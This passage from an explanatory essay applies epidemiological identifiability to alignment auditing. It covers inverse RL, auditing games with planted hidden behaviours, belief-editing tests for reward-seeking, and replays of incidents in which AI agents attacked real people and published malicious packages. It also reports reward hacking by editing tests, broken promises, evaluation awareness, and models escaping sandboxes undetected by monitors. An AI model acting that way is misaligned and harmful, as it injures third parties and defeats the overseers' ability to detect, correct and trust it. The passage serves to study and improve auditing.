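| Average reward for harmless sentences | 11.1 | 7.1 |
| Average reward for toxic sentences | 1.1 | −18.6 |
| Toxicity probability before RLHF | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| After RLHF with the original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| After RLHF with the reconstructed reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |

The reconstructed reward worked about as well as the original. For the larger model this is weak evidence, because the original reward had barely reduced toxicity.

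To see how many rewards fit, Joselowitz and colleagues also ran the 70M reconstruction for 60 passes through the data and kept the reward from each pass. Eight of the 60 rewards classified sentences about equally well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) above 0.80, but some rewarded harmless sentences highly while others penalised toxic sentences heavily. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength, since each reward might reflect a different human preference.

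Some of the differences between these rewards may be what Amin and Singh would call representational. For example, if we subtract 12 from every score in the 70M column, harmless sentences average −0.9 and toxic ones −10.9. This turns a reward for harmless text into a penalty for toxic text, but the same sentence still scores higher in every comparison. The 60 rewards are also successive stages of a single fit, so they probably cover only a small part of the set of rewards that fit.

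Comparing toxic text with harmless text also made the training goal much easier to infer, because toxicity was the most obvious difference between them. An auditor who didn't know what a model's developers had rewarded would not know how to sort the outputs.

### Does more evidence narrow the set?

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. For each prompt, they take one reply from a model before RLHF and one from the same model afterwards. They assume that the chance of preferring the later reply, $o^+$, to the earlier one, $o^-$, is

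$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\alpha\,\theta \cdot [\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-)]\right)}$$

Here φ(o) is the list of numbers the language model uses to represent a reply, θ is the list of weights to infer, and α is a fixed constant that sets the amount of noise. This is the noisily optimal agent's choice rule when there are only two options.

Treating a whole reply as one action with no later consequences removes most of the structural ambiguity in advance, because there are no future rewards to trade off against immediate ones. RLHF usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the original model. If training reached its optimum, the reward for reply o to prompt p would follow from the probabilities before and after:

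$$R(o) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(o \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(o \mid p)} + c(p)$$

Only c(p) is unknown, and it cannot affect the choice between two replies to the same prompt. In practice, training stops before reaching the optimum and an auditor sees a limited number of replies, so the uncertainty that Bou and colleagues try to reduce is largely a practical identifiability problem.

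Their main test used Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They split the pairs into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next. To measure how far the distribution had narrowed, they used the log-determinant, the logarithm of a quantity that shrinks with its volume:

| | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
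| Pairs ranked correctly | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Separation of toxic from harmless text (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Bou and colleagues conclude that the five rounds made the reward much more identifiable, even though accuracy hardly changed. The fall in the log-determinant is large partly because it is summed over every weight. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, and with one weight for each number, a fall of 701 means the standard deviation of a typical weight is only about 16 percent smaller.

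The log-determinant can also fall while an ambiguity remains, because the calculation treats the weights as independent. Suppose two features always change together in the data, so that the choices depend only on the sum of their weights, like F + I in the ultimatum game. If the standard deviation of each weight starts at 1, no amount of data can bring it below 0.71, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the choices unchanged. An approximation that ignores this trade-off would give a standard deviation that shrinks towards zero as data are added.

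Using the inferred rewards to train the original model gives better evidence. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text, and toxicity fell about as far as with the true reward. More data of the same kind helped here, as we would expect when the non-identifiability is practical rather than structural.

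The distribution can also show where not to trust the inferred reward. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant marker words into some prompts and tried to identify the affected replies from the uncertainty in the reward. This method scored 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for an ordinary toxicity classifier.

### Stricter requirements on the same data

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) claim a provable reduction in non-identifiability. Their method, failure-aware IRL, sets a stricter condition for "failures", the pairs of replies that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Ordinary pairs must satisfy $\theta \cdot d \ge M$, where d is the difference between the two replies' features and M is the required margin, and failures must meet a larger margin. Their theorem is that fewer rewards meet the stricter conditions.

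A stricter margin rules out some rewards, but so would any added requirement, whether or not it brought us closer to the model's real reward. The stricter margin uses the same pairs as before, so it adds an assumption but no data. It also excludes very little. Suppose a reward separates a difficult pair by 0.8 and the required margin rises to 1.6. That reward no longer qualifies, but doubling all its scores produces one that does, and the ranking of replies stays the same. If the original margin is positive, every reward that met the old conditions has a scaled-up copy that meets the new ones.

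The experiments are more informative. Patel and colleagues generated 20,000 pairs of replies for each of several small models, from before and after training against toxicity. One version of their method finds failures by looking for small margins, while another also uses toxicity labels. They compared the inferred rewards with the true one using a version of Skalse and Abate's STARC distance. The results for the 410M Pythia model were:

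| Method | F1 score (higher is better) | Distance from the true reward (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum-margin IRL | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Standard maximum-entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures found with labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found with labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures found without labels | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

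Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels recovered the reward most faithfully, but in their table its reward is among the furthest from the true one, further than those of the standard methods. This version also classified text best, so a good classification score is weak evidence that a method has recovered the true reward. Only the versions with labels came closer than the standard methods, and the labels are new information about what the training rewarded.

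### Assuming that there are only a few motives

A model with fewer parameters leaves less room for ambiguity. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, applied a theory of polite speech to language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake, a taster privately rates it from one to five stars, and the language model chooses among eight things the taster might say. The theory explains these choices by three motives: to inform the baker, to make the baker feel good, and to appear to balance the two in a certain way.

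Eight options and five ratings give 35 independent probabilities, which the theory must fit with five parameters. Murthy and colleagues could partly check the result because they sometimes set the goal themselves. When a prompt told the models to be informative or kind, the inferred weights moved in the expected direction, and by more than in people given the same instructions. On choices held back from the fit, the mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random.

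The theory can be precise because it leaves out other motives. If a model chose its words to please its evaluator, the fit would have to attribute that choice to a desire to inform, kindness or concern for appearances. Similarly, assuming constant transmission makes an estimated fatality rate precise.

### Auditing games

Real audits are harder than these reconstructions because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and other people try to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways the developers did not intend, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it. In a different game, the auditors could only send prompts and read replies, which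 was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Games with people are hard to repeat because an auditor who has learned the answer cannot play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent and built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or synthetic documents, which are invented texts that describe the model as behaving that way. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess, which makes 56 models.

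The auditing agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw text fragments for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
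| Many replies whose opening words the auditor has chosen | 51.6% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are all black-box tools that take the model out of the situation in which it learned to conceal its behaviour. One such behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When one of the tools made a model with this behaviour write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for one model and 14 of 16 for another. Ordinary conversation rarely revealed it.

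The agent's success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned from synthetic documents. It succeeded in 22.2 percent on the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and then received the more effective training against confession.

Smaller tests produced higher success rates. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, though the researchers had not trained the models to hide the sabotage.

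All of these rates may be too optimistic for goals that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's representations, while a goal that arises during ordinary training may be spread more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses auditing games to evaluate interpretability tools, also warns that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

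### Is looking inside a model like an antibody survey?

A model's internal activity might provide an independent check, as antibody tests do for an epidemic. Researchers can measure it without relying on the model's replies, and it is closer to whatever produces those replies.

In the AuditBench experiments, tools that read or change a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from synthetic documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tools lowered the rate by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training, and they never did as well as the best black-box tools.

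Using ordinary conversation, the agent discovered the model's opposition to AI regulation in one run out of 16. With access to a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity down into features that people can interpret, it succeeded in eight runs out of 16. Some of the active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked the model about AI policy, and the answers revealed the bias. The features only suggested what to ask, whereas an antibody survey provides the missing number directly. In another model, which cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features related to programming problems, but the agent didn't work out what they meant.

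Epidemiologists can also correct a survey for its error rates, which they estimate by testing people whose infection status they already know. Tools for inspecting models mostly lack this calibration. The attempt to make models more honest often made them admit to faults they did not have. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot be used to measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. Treutlein and colleagues included two harmless models, and their auditor accused neither, but an auditor that wrongly accused half of all harmless models would have a one in four chance of the same result.

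Changing a model's internal activity can give stronger evidence about its motives than monitoring that activity. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper by Højmark and colleagues, summarises an example of each from Anthropic. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of internal activity detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was representing a grader, the automated process that scores its work, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. This doesn't show that the model used the representation. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which shows that its behaviour depended on the representation.

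### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues found a way to distinguish two motives without examining the model's internals. A reward-seeking model does what it believes its grader rewards, while an intent-aligned model does what its users or developers want. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what those people want.

The solution is to change what the model believes. Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a shorter expression called a comprehension. The two motives then predict:

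| What the model believes | Reward-seeking model | Model that follows users |
|---|---|---|
| The grader and users both prefer loops | Loops | Loops |
| The grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Comprehensions | Loops |
| The grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Loops | Comprehensions |

This serves the same purpose as the second environment in Cao and colleagues' theorem. The motive stays fixed while the situation changes in a way that affects the two explanations differently. Cao and colleagues assume the observer knows both environments exactly, but here the second environment exists only in the model's beliefs, and researchers have to make sure the model has absorbed them.

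To change the beliefs, Højmark and colleagues trained models on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, articles and style guides. The documents described what each party preferred but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so a model could not copy the behaviour. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been easier, but models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test, which is the evaluation awareness that Santos-Grueiro describes. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the conflict between a grader and its users as a test and wrote the code that the users preferred.

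An early version of the method changed beliefs about only one party, and it failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and used comprehensions. The new belief about one party had changed the model's belief about another. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model on documents that set the parties against each other, with the preferences reversed in the second copy. They measured the difference in log-odds:

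$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is how often the model uses comprehensions when the grader supposedly prefers them and the other party doesn't, and $p_2$ is how often it uses them when the preferences are reversed. A positive Δ means the model follows the grader's supposed preference over the other party's. If the documents make comprehensions more common regardless of who prefers them, both terms rise and the effect largely cancels in Δ.

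#### Checking the method on planted motives

Højmark and colleagues first trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users didn't than when those preferences were reversed.

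On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the training, saying that the original model already favoured the grader and the new motive was not firmly established. This is plausible, since the training did move the model towards users, but the result also shows how hard it is to know exactly what goal a model has been given.

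Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied an independent test with two models it had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests that checked their work. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already noticed that the gpt-oss model seemed to seek reward more openly.

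#### What happened during the training of o3

The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. This training was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. For each stage, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies, covering three coding habits, six pairs of parties and both directions of each conflict.

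Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whichever party opposed it. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little. If later versions had merely become better at absorbing documents, we would expect those choices to have changed too. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

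Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a file-editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. The documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that demanded honesty, or the reverse:

| | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty |
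|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

The 87 percent shows that the late version's honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. Someone who saw only its 9 percent might conclude that it had become more honest than the early version, which broke its promise 24 percent of the time.

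#### What changing beliefs cannot settle

These results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method compares only the parties that the researchers include, so a model could care more about something that no document mentions. If the method finds no difference, either the model isn't seeking reward or the documents didn't change its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and training many times before the results became reliable, and they warn that more capable models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

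The inference still depends on an assumed decision rule, in which the model acts on its beliefs to get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too, because a sufficiently strange decision rule could produce the same choices from any motive. The experiment directly measures how much the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Calling that dependence a motive is a further, fairly modest step.

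Even then, a model might be seeking the grader's approval for its own sake, or to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because both kinds of model change their behaviour in the same way when their beliefs about the grader change. The two could behave differently if the grader lost its power over them.

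## Observation of frontier models: what their behaviour adds to a bare count

Auditors of frontier models, the most capable that companies have built, have no planted goal to check their answers against. But they have a much more detailed record of the models' behaviour than a death curve gives of an epidemic.

A death series gives one number a day, and nobody can rerun March 2020 in Britain with a later lockdown. The record of one AI agent's run from 2026 contains 1,881 actions, what the model read before each one, and much of its written reasoning. Investigators can also return the model to any point in the run, change what it has read, and let it continue as many times as they like, so each replay serves as a second environment.

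Details of a model's behaviour can matter even when the counts are equal. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated hacking exercises that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on eight models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to anyone outside the exercise, so a tester who only counted attacks would have rated them equally. But in explaining why they held back, Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. If those reasons are accurate, only GPT-5.5 would become more dangerous once the obstacles were gone.

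### Replaying an incident at the AI Security Institute

In July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as an exercise. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a stranger's software project and referred to the project's maintainer as a simulated character. AISI reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

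The model may have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise, or it may have been willing to attack a real person. Both explanations fit the transcript, but they predict different behaviour if the model learns that the maintainer is real.

To test them, Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary from just before the model submitted its code, of the kind agents rely on when a task is too long for their memory. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. The model resumed its task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access generated the results of its actions. In separate copies, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

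With about four additions, the model's usual answer became that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 31 percent.

A sincere mistake therefore doesn't fully explain the attack. If the model had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated, it should have attacked less often as its answers changed. An explicit ban had a large effect, but facts about who would be harmed did not.

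Whether a model's answers match its behaviour depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked despite answering yes. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models.

#### Explanations that survived the replays

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning it reached conclusions partly because those conclusions allowed it to finish its task. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, 90 percent of Mythos 5's answers cited a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file.

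Ordinary incompetence would probably produce errors in both directions, and it wouldn't explain why Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models. But the one-sidedness of the errors is weaker evidence against incompetence than it seems, because the maintainer was in fact a real person, and a bad argument for a true conclusion is harder to notice.

Alternatively, the model's alignment training may have worked better for answering direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. This would also produce correct answers alongside harmful actions, so the replays cannot distinguish it from motivated reasoning, and the two explanations may both be true. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model complete its tasks, but they call their evidence indirect and say that a firmer explanation would require information about the training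 process.

### False belief, recklessness or concealment

Anthropic had faced a similar choice a month earlier in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four incidents in the company's own tests. In the most serious one, the instructions said that Mythos 5 had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model published a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

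The first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed such attacks to a false belief, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said. By then it had compared three explanations with new evidence:

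| Explanation | Prediction | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere false belief | Evidence that the internet is real stops the attack | At one point in the run, such evidence raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent either way |
| Recklessness | The model continues while admitting that it may cause harm | It often did, and mostly stopped only when told unambiguously that the target was real |
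| Concealment | The model hides its actions | Anthropic found no attempt to do so |

Anthropic attributed the behaviour to recklessness combined with biased reasoning. To test for bias, it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but the model had clearly recognised only 1 percent as such during the run. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly but failed to do so in context.

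The timing also counts against a sincere mistake. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 percent of answers. By the 250th action, it did so in about 15 percent, even though evidence that the internet was real had kept accumulating.

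There is strong evidence that the model did not conceal its actions, because Anthropic had a full record of them, but weaker evidence that it did not conceal its beliefs. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that no operator would read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13 to 27 percent. Anthropic considers this effect small and found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

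Belief still made some difference. In one set of replays, Anthropic added a line stating that a host was on the public internet. The model then never published the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that 16 pieces of information stopped no attacks. The results may differ because Anthropic put its line in the latest output the model had read, whereas AISI put its additions in a summary of earlier work.

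Another of Anthropic's experiments shows that position can matter a great deal. It reminded the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the harmful action:

| Turns after the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The same instruction lost more than half its effect within three turns. An account based only on the model's goals, such as a strong preference for finishing the task, would not predict this drop. The drop suggests that the decision rule is part of the explanation, and that rule seems to favour continuing whatever the model has already started.

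In a different incident, another model, an unreleased one from Anthropic, stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, but in most replays it carried on. The original run alone could have led an observer to conclude that the model would never knowingly attack a real system. An epidemiologist with data from only one outbreak cannot check whether its course was similarly unrepresentative.

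A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted it to attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The replays showed that the three models, which had all broken into real systems, responded differently to information about what was real and what was allowed.

### When a model may recognise the test

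These experiments used simulations, and models that recognise a simulation may behave differently in it. Santos-Grueiro's theorem describes the extreme case, in which no test can reveal the difference. Researchers have tried to measure how close current models are to that case.

In AISI's 100 exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. The newer models may be better aligned, or they may be better at recognising a test of alignment. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2 percent of runs that it might be in such a test, while the more recent Anthropic models wrote this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the improvement to alignment.

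Anthropic thinks changes in training account for at least some of the improvement in its newer models. It found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation. This is better evidence than a comparison of finished models, because Anthropic changed the supposed cause directly. But the evaluation measured biased reasoning rather than attacks, and a model might recognise that evaluation as a test too.

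Measurements of test awareness are uncertain. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test unprompted in 2 percent of runs, but when AISI asked about the purpose of the exercise, 45 percent of its answers identified one. The model may have recognised many tests without mentioning it, or it may have considered the question only because AISI asked.

Evaluation awareness has since become almost universal in at least one test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. At that rate, only about 12 of 300 runs would lack such a remark. If the model behaved well in all 12, its failure rate when it did not suspect a test could still be as high as 22 percent.

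A model that believes everything is simulated may behave worse in a test than it would in reality, because it may see no reason to avoid harming people who do not exist. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32 percent may be higher than it would be on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while claiming that its target was simulated. They add that OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real.

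Attack rates also depend on the details of the simulation. In Anthropic's replication of its own incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, whereas AISI found that they delivered malicious code 1 percent of the time or less. The two organisations used different scenarios and counted different actions. Both found that Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than these newer models, and this ranking is more reliable than either set of percentages.

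### How long written reasoning will stay useful

Much of the evidence about these incidents comes from the models' written reasoning, a kind of evidence that a death curve lacks. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the AISI incident without it. But written reasoning can also mislead, and Anthropic found that new monitors which read a model's reasoning would have missed the incident in which Mythos 5 published the package.

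Visible reasoning is most informative when a model needs to write to solve a problem, and that need is shrinking. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models had managed only problems worth about six minutes. Recent models are also better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when instructed to, although this is still hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models omit content in this way in ordinary use.

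Actions alone are a weaker substitute. AISI instructed models to leave a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected version, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of runs. When it did try to leave, it succeeded without an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Undetected successes therefore made up about 16 percent of all its runs.

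Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models' ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. If that continues, each more capable generation will probably leave a less complete written record of its reasoning.

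### What an outside reviewer concluded

In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much such evidence can support. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of their alignment training or safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

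That last doubt can be stated as a formula. For any two explanations A and B,

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid A)}{P(\text{data} \mid B)}$$

Evidence changes the odds that a model is misaligned only if misaligned and safe models would produce that evidence at different rates. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that an audit would find nothing wrong with 90 percent of safe models and 60 percent of misaligned ones. A clean result then lowers that chance only to about 7 percent. If misaligned models passed as often as safe ones, the chance would stay at 10 percent, however many pages of transcript the auditor had read. Replays helped with the Mythos 5 incidents because a model that had made a sincere mistake would be expected to act differently, once it learned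 the truth, from one that had been reckless.

### Detailed data with the same limit

Epidemiologists can also use viral genomes, which are far more detailed than a count. The genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 letters, and copying errors accumulate as the virus spreads. Researchers can compare genomes from many patients to reconstruct a family tree of infections, then use it to estimate how quickly the virus was spreading at different times.

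In the simplest model of such trees, each infectious person infects others at a rate β and stops being infectious at a rate κ. Part of κ is the rate ψ at which researchers sequence people's infections, after which those people no longer infect anyone. Let U be β times the probability that an infection present τ days before the end of the study leads to at least one sequenced case. Then

$$\frac{dU}{d\tau} = \beta\psi + (\beta - \kappa)\,U - U^2$$

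The probability of any particular tree, given that researchers sequenced at least one case, depends on the three rates only through β − κ and βψ. These three epidemics therefore produce the same trees with the same probabilities:

| β, per day | κ, per day | ψ, per day | Share of infections sequenced | Average days infectious | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.032 | 64% | 20 | 5 |
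| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10% | 5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 1.7% | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Louca, McLaughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental identifiability limits in molecular epidemiology*, prove a more general result for rates that can change over time. For any history of an epidemic, there are countless others, many of them plausible and very different, that no number of such trees could distinguish from it. They call such an indistinguishable set a congruence class.

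Deaths from the early weeks of an outbreak determine little more than the growth rate, β − κ, but the trees built from the genomes also determine βψ. Either a clinical study of how long people stay infectious or a reliable estimate of the share of infections sequenced would then be enough to choose between the three rows.
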